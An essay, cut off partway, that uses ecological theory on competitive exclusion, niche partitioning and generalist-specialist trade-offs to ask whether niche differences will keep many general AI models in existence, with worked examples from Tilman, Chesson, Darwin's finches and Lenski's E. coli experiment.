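# Generalists, specialists and niche partitioning among general AI models

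## Niches, competition and the argument about AI

In niche partitioning, competitors coexist over the long term because each does best on a different part of what they compete for. Ecologists use the idea to explain how similar species share a habitat without one driving out the rest. Some writers on artificial intelligence have lately borrowed it to predict that the world will keep many different AI models rather than end up with one. However, competitors can divide a habitat only if no single type outperforms the others in every part of it. Large AI models each do many things well, so it is an open question whether they meet that condition.

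### Niches and competitive exclusion

A niche is the set of resources and conditions that allow a type to sustain itself. An animal's niche includes what it eats, where it shelters and what temperatures it survives. A specialist uses one niche or a few. The koala, which lives almost entirely on eucalyptus leaves, is among the most specialised mammals. A generalist uses many niches. The raccoon, for example, eats berries, insects, eggs and small animals. Most species fall in between.

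Competitive exclusion occurs when one competitor eliminates another that lives on the same limited resource but uses it less well. The biologist Garrett Hardin (1960) summarized the rule in *The Competitive Exclusion Principle* as "complete competitors cannot coexist". He described two populations that do not interbreed, live in the same territory and do the same thing there. If one multiplies even slightly faster than the other, it will eventually occupy the whole territory and the other will be extinct.

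Hardin used an imaginary bank to explain why a slight edge is enough for one competitor to displace another. The bank has two depositors, one earning 2 percent compound interest and the other 2.01 percent. Whenever the two accounts together reach two million dollars, the bank confiscates one million, taking from each depositor in proportion to the balance. The confiscations represent the limits that finite food and shelter place on growth. Because they are proportional, they leave the ratio between the accounts unchanged. With annual compounding, however, the difference in interest shifts that ratio each year by a factor of 1.0201/1.02, or about 1.0001, in favour of the second depositor. Starting from equal balances, the second account needs roughly 7,000 years to become twice the size of the first, and about 47,000 years to hold 99 percent of the money, which is fast for evolution. A smaller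 difference in interest would take longer to produce the same result.

Hardin added that no two real processes run at exactly equal rates, so one competitor always has some advantage. But it can be hard to predict which one. In experiments lasting more than a decade, Thomas Park and collaborators kept two species of flour beetle together in closed containers. One species always died out, but it was not always the same species, even under the same conditions.

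When similar species live side by side, then, something must keep them from competing directly. Hardin's example was the ground finches of the Galápagos Islands. The ornithologist David Lack at first accepted the prevailing view that the differences between their beaks had no particular importance for feeding. Larger species did tend to eat larger seeds, but earlier naturalists thought this was only a side effect of their larger beaks. Lack changed his mind when he applied the exclusion principle. Three species of ground finch shared the same habitat on the same islands, and if they had all lived on the same food, one of them should have eliminated the other two. Lack concluded that the differences in beak and diet did matter. Dividing food by seed size in this way is a simple example of niche partitioning.

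Hardin admitted that there is a circularity in this reasoning. An ecologist who finds two apparently identical species living together keeps the principle and looks harder for a difference. Hardin defended this habit by comparing the principle to Newton's first law, which also can't be tested by itself because gravity acts on every body. Even if one accepts his defence, coexistence alone proves little about niches, because someone still has to find the difference and show that it explains the coexistence.

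*Anthropogenically driven spatial niche partitioning in a large herbivore assemblage* (Arumoogum, Marshal and Parrini, 2023) briefly summarises how later ecologists built on the principle. Limiting similarity is the idea that two species can overlap only so much and still coexist. Character displacement is evolved divergence between similar species where they live together and compete.

Hardin also thought that the principle applied to trade, and quoted the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand on two merchants who sell identical products. Whichever merchant charges less takes all the business, so they keep undercutting each other with no natural end. Merchants can escape this by forming a cartel, lobbying for laws that restrain competition, or selling something slightly different, with patents and copyright to protect the difference. Governments can also step in with antimonopoly laws. Of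 these measures, only selling something different is niche partitioning, because the others keep competitors in business while they pursue the same customers.

### General models and specialised systems

In the AI version of the question, the competitors are models. A general model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a single AI model that a company trains and sells for a very wide range of tasks, from writing software to summarising contracts. A specialised system, such as a chess program or a model for reading X-rays, is built, trained or adapted for a single domain. Both are now mostly neural networks. A network's parameters are adjustable numbers that set the strengths of the connections between its units. Training adjusts those numbers over a vast number of examples to improve the network's outputs, and training compute is the amount of calculation this takes. The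 first and largest stage of training a leading general model uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Developers can use an existing model to build a specialised one. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on material from one field, such as a large collection of radiological images. Distillation trains a "student" model on the outputs of a more powerful and usually larger "teacher", which passes on much of the teacher's ability with relatively little compute.

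A niche for an AI model is a set of tasks and customers that can sustain it. The analogy with animals is loose here, since models do not breed. A model "survives" if enough people use it or pay for it for its owner to keep running it and building successors.

### One AI or many

In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Such an agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A world dictatorship or a democratic world republic could be a singleton, and so could a superintelligent machine if nothing else were strong enough to thwart it. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life originating on Earth would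 eventually form one.

Some people expect competition between AI developers to end with a single winner. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, describe a "dominance doctrine" in which the first developer to automate AI research keeps extending its lead until nobody can catch up. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) dismisses the expectation of a single winning company as the "singleton fallacy". The alternative is a multipolar world, with several independent powerful AI systems or owners. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* treats the two as ends of a wide spectrum. This seems right, since a world with one dominant system and a dozen weak ones doesn't clearly fit either description.

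The number of decision-makers can differ from the number of distinct models. As Bostrom pointed out, a singleton could contain an enormous variety of independent agents with their own goals, while half a dozen rival companies could all run close copies of one best design. Still, if different models hold niches that only they can fill, that is a reason to expect several independent owners to last.

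Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence*, offer a worked-out version of this idea. They score an AI system on capability (C), the trust that institutions place in it (T), affordability (A) and compliance with a country's own rules on data and language (S), each on a scale from 0 to 1. The system's fitness F in a given environment is the weighted sum

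F = w_C·C + w_T·T + w_A·A + w_S·S,

where the weights add up to one and differ from place to place. A regulated European bank might give trust a weight of 0.35 and compliance 0.30, whereas a Silicon Valley start-up might put 0.45 on capability and 0.30 on affordability. When two environments have sufficiently different weights, Baciak and colleagues argue, the best system for one is not the best for the other, and AI models split into something like separate species.

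This result requires a trade-off between the measures as well as different weights. If one system scored highest on all four measures, it would have the highest F under any weights, and the bank and the start-up would buy the same product. Baciak and colleagues introduce a trade-off by assuming that trust falls once a model grows past a certain size, because larger models are harder to audit and to keep within bounds. They leave fully calibrating the framework against real data to future work.

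*Emergent Specialization in Learner Populations* (2026) studies a population of machine learning programs that face several niches. In each round, only the best performer receives a positive update. The learners come to specialise without being instructed to do so or rewarded for being different. Softer competition undermines this specialisation because learners can then hedge across niches. This shows that exclusion can produce diversity, but the experimenters chose the update rule, and a company that loses one round in a market can keep improving its model.

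Niches are only one possible reason for coexistence. Even in ecology, *Ecological Niche Characteristics of the Diets of Three Sympatric Rodents* lists niche differentiation alongside other hypotheses, such as intermediate disturbance, in which events like fires and storms keep interrupting competition before the best competitor can eliminate the rest. Plankton are a well-known hard case, because far more species live together in small patches of open sea, on sunlight and a few dissolved minerals, than a simple reading of the exclusion principle would allow.

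Many AI models could coexist for reasons other than niche partitioning. The AI researcher Beren Millidge, in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), asks why the world contains so many agents in different niches, but defers that question and turns to other forces. A leader whose rivals are only months behind may have too little time to turn the lead into control. If each round of self-improvement brings smaller gains than the last, the lead may not grow. Weaker AIs could also ally against the strongest, as players do in multiplayer strategy games. Governments may deliberately keep several suppliers going, since a government with one capable vendor has no leverage over it. Any of these forces could preserve many AI models even if they all did the same things equally well. The argument below concerns only niche partitioning.

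### The argument in four steps

1. Competitors divide niches stably only if each outperforms the others somewhere.
2. Under continued improvement, this lasts only if gains in one niche cost performance in another.
3. General AI models face no such cost, or one that shrinks with scale.
4. So niche partitioning will not keep general AI models many.

The first step is close to a remark by the ecologist A. J. Nicholson, which Hardin quotes: for a steady state, "each species must possess some advantage over all other species" in some factor that limits its numbers. Two AI models might compete in two niches, contract law and radiology. If model A is better at law and model B at radiology, each has a niche, but if A is better at both, B has none. The extreme case is a hypothetical species that is the best competitor in every niche, which ecologists sometimes call a Hutchinsonian demon. We can call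 it a superspecies for short, though biologists normally use that word for a group of closely related species living in separate areas.

Step 2 is about change over time. A leads in law this year, but B's owner will be working to catch up. If B can improve at law without getting worse at radiology, nothing prevents B from overtaking A and holding both niches, and nothing prevents A from doing the same to B. A trade-off would prevent this. A trade-off is a constraint under which better performance in one niche means worse performance in another at a stated budget. The budget is whatever the comparison holds fixed, which may be the number of parameters, the training compute, or the cost per answer.

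We can plot every model that anyone could build within a fixed budget, with performance at law on the horizontal axis and performance at radiology on the vertical axis. If there is a trade-off between the two tasks, the outer edge of the cloud of points slopes downwards. The best model at law is then different from the best model at radiology, and moving along the edge improves performance at one task while reducing it at the other. If there is no trade-off, the cloud has a corner at the top right, where a single model is best at both. The finches face a trade-off because a bird has one beak, which cannot be both large and small.

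Step 3 is the claim about AI, and the one Baciak and colleagues would reject. It concerns how far a generalist falls short of a specialist in the specialist's own niche. If the best radiology system for a given budget reads 90 out of 100 scans correctly and a general model with the same budget reads 84, the shortfall is six scans in 100. The strong version of the claim is that there is no shortfall at any model size. The weaker version is that small general models do fall short because of their breadth, but the gap closes as models grow.

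The conclusion in step 4 is only that if many general models survive, it will not be because each is the best at something. This does not imply a singleton, or even that one model will win, because close races, wary governments or coalitions of weaker competitors could keep several near-identical general models in business indefinitely.

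## When a generalist drives out specialists

Niche partitioning requires each competitor to outperform the others somewhere (step 1 of the argument), but this is not sufficient. A generalist can be worse than every specialist in the specialist's own niche and still drive all of them out. Whether it does depends on how much worse it is, how many niches there are and how evenly the habitat supplies them.

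### The lowest level a competitor can live on

When species compete for a single resource, ecologists measure competitive strength by R* ("R star"), the lowest level of the resource on which a species can persist. A population with plenty of the resource grows and depletes it until births only just replace deaths. The resource level at that point is the species' R*. Suppose species A needs 0.3 units of phosphate to keep its numbers steady and species B needs only 0.2. At 0.25 units, A shrinks while B still grows, so B depletes the phosphate to 0.2 and A dies out. B wins even if A grows faster when phosphate is plentiful. Hardin's bank analogy assumes the two growth rates, whereas R* explains why the winner has an advantage.

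The ecologist David Tilman (1980), in *Resources*, extended this reasoning to two resources, using a graph with the level of one resource on each axis. For each species, Tilman drew a line through every combination of levels at which births equal deaths. The species' population grows with more of either resource and shrinks with less. If one species' line lies closer to the origin along its whole length, that species can live on less of both resources, and it displaces the other from every habitat that either could occupy. If the lines cross, both species can hold steady at the crossing point.

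For two species to coexist stably, their lines must cross, and each must also consume relatively more of the resource that limits its own growth more, so that it holds itself back more than it holds back its rival. If each consumes relatively more of what limits the other, one of them wins, and which one depends on their starting numbers. Even when both conditions are met, a habitat that provides far too much of one resource relative to the other will end up with a single species.

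Tilman tested the theory on two freshwater algae, *Asterionella formosa* and *Cyclotella meneghiniana*, which both need phosphate and silicate. *Asterionella* consumes about 87 units of silicate for each unit of phosphate, and *Cyclotella* only about 6. Using earlier measurements of how each alga used the nutrients, Tilman predicted that *Asterionella* would win where silicate was plentiful relative to phosphate, that *Cyclotella* would win where it was relatively scarce, and that the two would coexist at intermediate ratios. Laboratory competition experiments closely matched these predictions. The model also accounted for over 70 percent of the variance in the two species' relative abundance along a natural gradient in Lake Michigan, although Tilman had to assume that both died at the same rate there and that the nutrients were near a steady state.

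### A worked example

A model small enough to solve by hand shows how good a generalist has to be. Each type lives on two resources, and its growth rate per individual is

growth = e₁R₁ + e₂R₂ − 1,

where R₁ and R₂ are the current levels of the resources, e₁ and e₂ are the efficiencies with which the type turns them into growth, and the 1 covers upkeep and deaths. Either resource can sustain a type by itself, so they are what Tilman calls substitutable. (Revenue is substitutable in the same way, since an AI company can pay for its computers with money from lawyers or from hospitals.) The habitat keeps renewing both resources, and with no consumers present each would settle at a level of 3.

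We start with two specialists, each with an efficiency of 1 on its own resource and 0 on the other. A specialist grows at R − 1, so its R* is 1. Each multiplies until it has brought its own resource down to 1. Neither affects the other, so this is complete niche partitioning.

Next a generalist arrives with the same efficiency g on both resources. Ecologists use an invasion test to find out whether it can establish itself. They imagine adding so few newcomers that the resource levels don't noticeably change, and check whether those few increase. With both resources at 1, the generalist grows at g + g − 1 = 2g − 1, which is positive whenever g is above 0.5.

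The test must also be repeated with a few specialists entering a population of generalists. Generalists living alone stop growing when 2gR = 1, so they hold each resource at 1/(2g). At that level, the specialists grow at a rate of 1/(2g) − 1.

| Generalist's efficiency (g) | Growth of a few generalists among specialists | Level at which generalists alone hold each resource | Growth of a few specialists among generalists | Outcome |
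|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | +1.2 | 0.45 | −0.55 | Generalist excludes both specialists |
| 0.6 | +0.2 | 0.83 | −0.17 | Generalist excludes both specialists |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | Tie |
| 0.4 | −0.2 | 1.25 | +0.25 | Generalist fails |

The generalist with g = 1.1 is a superspecies, so its appearance immediately ends niche partitioning. *Trade-offs drive resource specialization and the gradual establishment of ecotypes* (2013) traces the term to Tilman and says that, without trade-offs, populations evolve towards such a generalist and a few species come to dominate. Extinction, geography and chance are then the only sources of diversity.

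At g = 0.6, the generalist drives out both specialists, even though it is 40 percent less efficient than each specialist on that specialist's resource and would lose if only one resource existed. It wins because it has the same upkeep as a specialist but draws on both resources. When both resources stand at 0.9, a specialist takes in 0.9 against an upkeep of 1 and shrinks, while the generalist takes in 0.54 from each, or 1.08 in total, and grows. It keeps growing until both resources fall to about 0.83, where neither specialist can survive.

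A generalist can invade more easily when there are more niches. With n resources, each held at 1 by its own specialist, a generalist with efficiency g grows at a rate of ng − 1, so it can invade whenever g exceeds 1/n. With ten resources, an efficiency just over 0.1 is enough. The loss of efficiency from being a generalist, 1 − g in this model, has to exceed 50 percent to protect two specialists and 90 percent to protect ten.

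*On the Sympatric Evolution and Evolutionary Stability of Coexistence by Relative Nonlinearity* reports a similar result in a rather different model, where species specialise in either large or small fluctuations of a resource. Two such specialists can coexist, but there is usually a generalist strategy that can invade either of them and that neither can invade. This generalist excludes both specialists.

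Partitioning requires that no type be best at everything, but that is not sufficient. Generality must also reduce performance enough. This supports the argument's conclusion about AI, because specialised models could still lose even if the strong version of step 3 is false and general models fall somewhat short of them everywhere. But in the model the generalist wins by eating the specialists' food, which may not carry over to AI. A hospital that can buy a better radiology system has no reason to settle for a worse one just because lawyers use it too.

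### When one resource is more plentiful

The example so far has assumed that the habitat supplies both resources equally. If it doesn't, one specialist may survive. A generalist that uses both resources with the same efficiency removes the same fraction of each, so it leaves them in the same proportions as the supply. When it lives alone, it also keeps the sum of the two resource levels at 1/g, so the level of resource 1 is its share of the total supply divided by g. A specialist on resource 1 needs that level to be above 1, so a specialist can invade if its resource's share of the supply is greater than g.

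If g = 0.6 and the total supply is 6, as before, but the split is 70 to 30, the generalist alone would hold resource 1 at about 1.17 and resource 2 at 0.5. A specialist on resource 1 can grow in those conditions, and it grows until it has brought resource 1 down to 1. Resource 2 then settles at about 0.67, which is too little for the other specialist but enough for the generalist to break even, since 0.6 × (1 + 0.67) is 1. The generalist and the specialist on resource 1 therefore coexist indefinitely.

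Tilman described a similar case with two species that each use whichever of two resources is better for them at the moment, and a third that uses both together. The third species displaces the other two when the supply of resources is balanced, but coexists with one of them when the supply favors either resource strongly enough.

A specialist can't survive against a superspecies, whose g is 1 or more, however uneven the supply of resources, because no resource's share of the supply can exceed 1. Against a weaker generalist, a specialist can survive if its resource's share is greater than g. When g is 0.6, for example, that share must be more than 60 percent. The same rule applies to any number of resources. If there are ten and g is 0.2, a specialist whose resource provides 30 percent of the supply survives, and one whose resource provides 10 percent doesn't. In this model specialists last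 longest in the biggest niches, contrary to the common picture of specialists surviving in small ones.

### Chesson's inequality

The ecologist Peter Chesson put the conditions for two competitors into a single inequality. Song, Barabás and Saavedra (2019), in *On the Consequences of the Interdependence of Stabilizing and Equalizing Mechanisms*, give it as

ρ < κ₁/κ₂ < 1/ρ.

The symbol ρ (rho) stands for niche overlap. It is 0 when two species have no effect on each other, and 1 when competition between them is, on average, as strong as competition within each. The fitness ratio κ₁/κ₂ (kappa) compares how strong the two are as competitors overall. The more two species overlap, the more evenly matched they have to be to coexist. If ρ is 0.5, they can coexist even if one is up to twice as fit as the other. If ρ is 0.9, a fitness advantage of about 11 percent is enough for one to exclude the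 other.

Both quantities come from four measurable effects. If a₁₂ is the proportional reduction in species 1's growth that one individual of species 2 causes, and likewise for the other pairs, then

ρ = √(a₁₂a₂₁ / a₁₁a₂₂) and κ₁/κ₂ = √(a₂₁a₂₂ / a₁₂a₁₁).

The inequality holds exactly when a₁₁ is greater than a₂₁ and a₂₂ is greater than a₁₂, meaning that each species limits its own growth more than it limits its rival's. The same condition makes Tilman's crossing points stable.

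The worked example fits this form if we simplify it so that each resource falls linearly as consumers increase. The two specialists have an overlap of 0, so they can coexist at any fitness ratio. A specialist and the generalist have an overlap of 1/√2, or about 0.71, whatever the value of g, so they coexist only if the generalist's fitness is between 0.71 and 1.41 times the specialist's. With both resources starting at a level of 3, the ratio is 1.24 when g is 0.4, 1.53 when g is 0.6 and 1.80 when g is 1.1. Making the generalist more efficient therefore raises the ratio past the limit for coexistence without changing the overlap.

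The weak generalist with g = 0.4 can coexist with either specialist but not with both. It failed in the table even though its figure of 1.24 is inside the range, because the inequality covers only two species at a time. With just one specialist present, the generalist can live on the resource that nobody else is using. When the other specialist arrives, the generalist no longer has a resource to itself and dies out.

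Song and colleagues warn about this kind of extrapolation. With more than two species, passing the invasion test is neither necessary nor sufficient for coexistence. Some communities are stable even though a member that disappeared could not return, and in others a successful invader causes further extinctions. They also show that overlap and fitness are rarely independent in models that track resources explicitly, so a change that reduces the overlap between two species can also alter their fitness ratio and make coexistence harder. The worked example is unusual because overlap and fitness are independent in it.

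### Jacks of all trades

In ecology, the jack-of-all-trades principle is the idea that a type able to use many niches does worse in each than a type specialised for it. According to *The problem of mediocre generalists*, the ecologist Richard Levins asked why every species isn't a generalist, given that every natural environment varies and a generalist can use more of it. He reasoned that adapting to several environments must have some drawback, since specialists persist. He built models with such a drawback to see when it would favour specialists, and the outcome depended on the shape of the trade-off and the kind of variation in the environment.

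The shape matters because a trade-off can be real and still too mild to protect anyone. Egas, Dieckmann and Sabelis (2004), in *Evolution Restricts the Coexistence of Specialists and Generalists*, describe a whole family of trade-offs with one formula,

e₁^(1/s) + e₂^(1/s) = 1,

where e₁ and e₂ are a type's efficiencies in two habitats and s is the strength of the trade-off. A full specialist has efficiencies of 1 and 0. An even-handed generalist has the same efficiency g in both, and solving the formula for g gives 2 to the power −s.

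When s is 1, the trade-off is a straight line. A type loses a point of efficiency in one habitat for every point it gains in the other, and g is 0.5, which gives the tie in the table above. When s is below 1, the curve bulges outwards and a generalist gives up less than it gains. At s = 0.5, g is about 0.71. When s is above 1, the curve sags inwards, and at s = 2, g is only 0.25. So in the worked example, specialists survive an even supply only if the curve sags. All of these curves slope downwards, so they all satisfy the rule that no type is best at everything.

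This agrees with the classical theory, which Wickman, Diehl and Brännström (2019) summarise in *Evolution of resource specialisation in competitive metacommunities*. They report that Levins (1962), MacArthur and Levins (1964) and several later studies found that consumers with different specialities can coexist on perfectly substitutable resources only if the trade-off favours specialists, meaning that a type takes in most in total when it concentrates on one resource. Wickman and colleagues extended this result to less substitutable resources. As resources come closer to being essential, so that a consumer needs some of both, the trade-off has to favour specialists more strongly. Past a certain point, no trade-off in uptake alone will let two consumers coexist in a uniform habitat.

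When the mix of resources was allowed to vary from place to place, part of the pattern reversed. With substitutable resources and a trade-off that strongly favoured specialists, two extreme specialists took over both resources everywhere and excluded all other types. With a nearly linear trade-off, many types coexisted, each adapted to a different local mix. A mild disadvantage to being a generalist can therefore support a good deal of partitioning if the environment varies enough from place to place and competitors don't move too freely.

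Levins also considered the "grain" of the environment. In a fine-grained environment, an individual routinely meets all the resources, as the generalist in the worked example does. In a coarse-grained one, it spends long periods in a single patch. Grain greatly affects how efficient a generalist must be to invade. If our generalist can't use both resources at once and has to divide its time equally between them, its growth among the specialists is g/2 + g/2 − 1, or g − 1, so it needs an efficiency above 1 to invade. Even a slight loss of efficiency from being a generalist now protects the specialists. Much of the disagreement about whether a slightly inferior generalist should win is about whether using both resources increases its total intake or only divides its time.

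A common way to build the principle into a model is to give every species the same total performance and let each spread it broadly or narrowly. *Coexistence of Specialist and Generalist Species Is Shaped by Dispersal* (Büchi and Vuilleumier, 2014) does this with bell curves. Each species' fecundity is highest in its ideal environment and falls as conditions move away from it. The area under the curve is the same for all species, so one with twice the niche breadth has half the peak. In the worked example the equivalent rule would be g = 1/n, which is exactly where the generalist and the specialists tie, so one might expect other factors to decide the outcome.

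Büchi and Vuilleumier simulated competition among 2 to 1,000 species on a grid of 625 cells with different environments, running each simulation for 1,000 time steps. Generalists did well when species could not disperse far, when few species were competing, and when disturbances kept wiping out local communities. When simulations started with more species, the broadest generalists died out, and average niche breadth fell from about 0.5 to about 0.1 on a scale with a maximum of 1. Some runs ended with as many as 180 species still present, but Büchi and Vuilleumier describe that end state as a very slow transition, so some of this coexistence might not last.

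The severity of the trade-off was also decisive in the simulations in *Trade-offs drive resource specialization and the gradual establishment of ecotypes*, some of which used Avida, a platform on which self-copying computer programs mutate and compete. Populations split into specialists, which became more specialised as the trade-off became more severe. When the inflow of resources was high, generalists evolved instead, because competition was too weak to put them at a disadvantage.

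Generalists and specialists can coexist because of a trade-off within each niche rather than between niches. *Trade-Offs, Food Web Structure, and the Coexistence of Habitat Specialists and Generalists* (McPeek, 1996) discusses damselflies in North American lakes, where the top predators are fish in some lakes and large dragonflies in others. Each species of the genus *Enallagma* keeps to one kind of lake, because defences that work against fish fail against dragonflies and vice versa. Species of the related genus *Ischnura* are abundant in both. The paper's food-web model shows how a generalist that suffers no penalty for living in both kinds of lake can still fail to displace the specialists, provided that within each lake one type is better at exploiting food and the other is better at surviving the local predator. *Population dynamics of generalist/specialist strategies in the feast-famine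 cycles* (2025) makes a comparable point about microbes. When nutrients alternate between plenty and scarcity, a trade-off between growing fast in good times and surviving bad ones determines whether generalists or specialists dominate.

These cases are a problem for the argument about AI as it stands. Step 3 is the claim that general models face no penalty for combining tasks such as law and radiology. Even if that is true, a different trade-off could divide the market, for example between models that give the best answers and models that give cheap ones.

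### Whether evolution gets there

An arrangement can be stable even if competitors would never reach it through small improvements. Egas and colleagues studied this possibility with two specialists and one generalist in two habitats. Wilson and Yoshimura (1994) had found that all three could coexist quite easily, provided conditions varied from year to year and individuals were reasonably good at choosing the better habitat. Variation helps the generalist because it can move into whichever habitat is relatively empty at the time. Wilson and Yoshimura had kept the three types fixed, but Egas and colleagues allowed them to evolve.

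They compared two versions of the trade-off. In the first, specialising in a habitat raises only how many individuals the habitat can support. Specialists could then always invade a population of generalists, and generalists could also invade the specialists if the trade-off was weak enough and there was enough variation, so all three types coexisted over a wide range of conditions. In the second, specialising also raises the rate of reproduction. Coexistence was then much rarer, and under many conditions specialists could not invade a population of generalists. The difference comes from how badly a specialist does in the wrong habitat. In the first version a full specialist dies there at once, so it always settles in the right one. In the second it only does poorly there, so it makes more mistakes about where to live and loses much of its advantage.

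Gradual evolution narrowed the possibilities further. It produced all three types from a single ancestor only when individuals were very good at choosing habitats and conditions varied strongly. The population first had to evolve towards the generalist strategy and then split into two diverging types. Each of these had to split again, and then two of the four resulting types became extreme specialists while the other two converged on the generalist strategy until one died out. In most other cases, evolution stopped at a single generalist or two extreme specialists.

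Still, wherever a generalist could invade two specialists, all three persisted, and the generalist's arrival strengthened the pressure on the specialists to stay specialised. Egas and colleagues concluded that such communities will mostly form when a generalist immigrates or arises through a mutation of large effect. AI developers can design a new type of system from scratch, while most biological evolution is confined to small steps, so this obstacle seems less serious for them.

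The model also shows that the threshold at s = 1 doesn't always hold. When the trade-off affected only how many individuals a habitat could support, there was a middle range in which the outcome depended on the starting point. A population that began near the generalist strategy stayed there, while one that began near either specialist strategy became fully specialised. When the trade-off also affected reproduction, even some curves that mildly favoured generalists led to full specialisation. Predicting the result may therefore require knowing which part of an organism's life the trade-off affects, as well as its rough shape.

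### Coexistence without niches

In ecology, the strongest challenge to step 1 is neutral theory, which Stephen Hubbell set out in 2001. Hubbell assumed that competing species, such as the trees in a forest, are all equivalent, and that their numbers rise and fall only through random births and deaths. Species occasionally die out by chance, and new ones arrive by migration or form when existing species split. A habitat can hold many species in this way even though none of them outperforms the others anywhere.

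In Chesson's terms, neutral species have a niche overlap of 1 and a fitness ratio of 1. No fitness ratio satisfies the inequality when the overlap is 1, so their coexistence isn't stable. A species that becomes rare has no tendency to recover, and its numbers change at random until they reach zero. In the simplest model, each generation is a random draw from the one before. Two equivalent species that start with equal shares of a habitat of 1,000 individuals then coexist for about 1,400 generations on average before one disappears. With a million individuals, they coexist for about 1.4 million generations. In the long run, the arrival of new species maintains diversity.

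Exact equality is also a demanding assumption, which Hardin rejected. Song and colleagues argue that under almost all biologically realistic conditions, neutral and niche coexistence do not form a continuum, because changes in niche overlap also change fitness. If they are right, we can't assume that nearly equal species need only a small niche difference to coexist. Few studies have measured both overlap and fitness in the field, but the plant communities measured this way appear to be far from neutral.

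Neutral theory therefore doesn't refute step 1, because step 1 is about stable partitioning, and neutral coexistence is neither stable nor a form of partitioning. But under neutral theory, several near-identical general models could also share a market for years, with chance determining which ones lost customers and new entrants replacing those that failed.

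## Divergence and the cost of generality in living things

Some competing species become more different where they live together. Neutral theory gives no reason to expect this, because it assumes that competing species are interchangeable. The biologists William L. Brown and E. O. Wilson named the pattern character displacement in 1956. They described pairs of closely related species whose ranges partly overlap. The two species can be hard to tell apart where each lives alone, but their form, behaviour or physiology makes them easy to distinguish where they live together.

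David Lack had already noticed an example in the Galápagos. On large islands where the medium ground finch and the small ground finch live together, beak size alone distinguishes the two species. On smaller islands that have only one of the two, its beak is intermediate in size.

Such a pattern has other possible explanations, such as different seeds on the smaller islands. In the late 1970s and early 1980s many ecologists came to doubt the early examples, and researchers later drew up six criteria for a convincing case. The differences between the species must be larger than chance would produce, must match differences in what the species use, and must be genetic. They must also have evolved where the species now meet. The species must compete for something scarce, and compete harder the more alike they are. The supply of resources must be the same where one species lives alone as where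 both live. Few single studies meet all six criteria.

### Finches in a drought

Peter and Rosemary Grant observed the whole process on Daphne Major, a small undisturbed island in the Galápagos. The medium ground finches there ate both small and large seeds, and at first no other species seriously competed with them for the large ones. In 1982 a breeding population of large ground finches arrived. The newcomers could open and eat the large seeds of the plant *Tribulus* three times as fast as the medium ground finches.

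For two decades this made little difference to beaks. Then in 2003 and 2004 hardly any rain fell, and the two species together ate most of the available food. Medium ground finches with large beaks died in great numbers, and the next generation had smaller beaks. *Evolution of Character Displacement in Darwin's Finches* (Grant and Grant, 2006) reported that this divergence came 22 years after the competitor arrived. By contrast, in the drought of 1977, before the large ground finches had settled on the island, medium ground finches with small beaks died in greater numbers, because most of the remaining seeds were large and hard.

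Genetic evidence supports this account. *A beak size locus in Darwin's finches facilitated character displacement* (2016) traces the change to a stretch of the genome containing the gene HMGA2. The finches carry two versions of this stretch, and birds with the large-beak version were at a strong disadvantage in the drought. The two versions separated early in the finches' history, so the population didn't need a new mutation. According to Science in the Classroom's *The search for beak genes in Darwin's finches*, clear evidence of character displacement in nature is hard to obtain, but the Daphne Major case meets rigorous criteria.

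Why did the loss of large seeds hurt the large-beaked birds more than the others? It could do so only if they were also worse at living on small seeds. Suppose that a large-beaked bird gathers 10 units of food an hour from large seeds and 4 from small ones, while a small-beaked bird gathers 6 from small seeds and can't open large ones. While large seeds last, the large-beaked bird does better. Once a competitor has eaten them, it gets 4 units against 6, and selection favours small beaks. (A bigger bird also needs more food, which has the same effect.)

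If the large-beaked bird could also gather 6 units from small seeds, the two kinds of bird would survive equally well after the large seeds had gone. Any large seeds the competitor missed would then give large-beaked birds an advantage, and the medium ground finch would come to resemble its competitor instead of diverging from it. Natural selection favours divergence only if a trait that suits one food is less suited to another.

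Other animals show the same kind of trade-off. In some lakes in western Canada, one species of threespine stickleback feeds in open water and another on the bottom. They differ in size, shape and the comb-like structures in their gills that strain food. Hybrids between the two do badly, which suggests that the trade-off is severe enough to put intermediate forms at a disadvantage. But where only one species of stickleback lives in a lake, it has an intermediate form, so a generalist can do well when neither specialist is present. In the Appalachian Mountains, two species of salamander look the same where they live apart, but their jaws differ where they meet. A jaw is a lever, so one that closes faster bites with less force. One species has the faster jaw and eats larger prey, while the other has the stronger jaw and eats smaller prey.

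### *E. coli* on a diet of glucose

We can't judge from cases of character displacement how common such trade-offs are, because biologists chose those cases for their divergence. Experiments with microbes are a fairer test. A researcher can keep a population in one environment for thousands of generations, freeze samples along the way, and compare the descendants with their ancestor in other environments.

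A population that evolves in one environment can become less fit in another for two main reasons. In antagonistic pleiotropy, a mutation that helps in one environment does harm in the other. In mutation accumulation, the population has stopped using some ability, so selection no longer removes mutations that damage that ability. Either process could explain why cave fish lost their eyes. Only antagonistic pleiotropy is a trade-off in the sense of step 2 of the argument about AI, because under mutation accumulation nothing prevents a population that needs both abilities from keeping them.

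The two processes should leave different traces. Antagonistic pleiotropy should cause losses early, while the population is adapting fastest, and should often cause the same losses in separate populations. Mutation accumulation should cause losses slowly and haphazardly, though faster in "mutators", which are lineages with faulty DNA repair and a mutation rate up to about 100 times higher than normal.

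The longest test is an experiment by Richard Lenski, who has kept 12 populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* growing with glucose as their only usable food. *The Origins of Specialization* (Cooper, 2014) reviews what happened to their ability to live on other foods. When Cooper, as a graduate student, asked whether the populations had become specialists, a colleague thought it obvious that they had.

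Over the first 2,000 generations, however, the populations gained fitness in other environments more often than they lost it. Researchers measured how fast one early clone respired on many different foods and found 171 gains and only 32 losses relative to its ancestor. Even on the foods where it respired more slowly, the clone was no less fit than its ancestor. Each of its five beneficial mutations seemed to help broadly.

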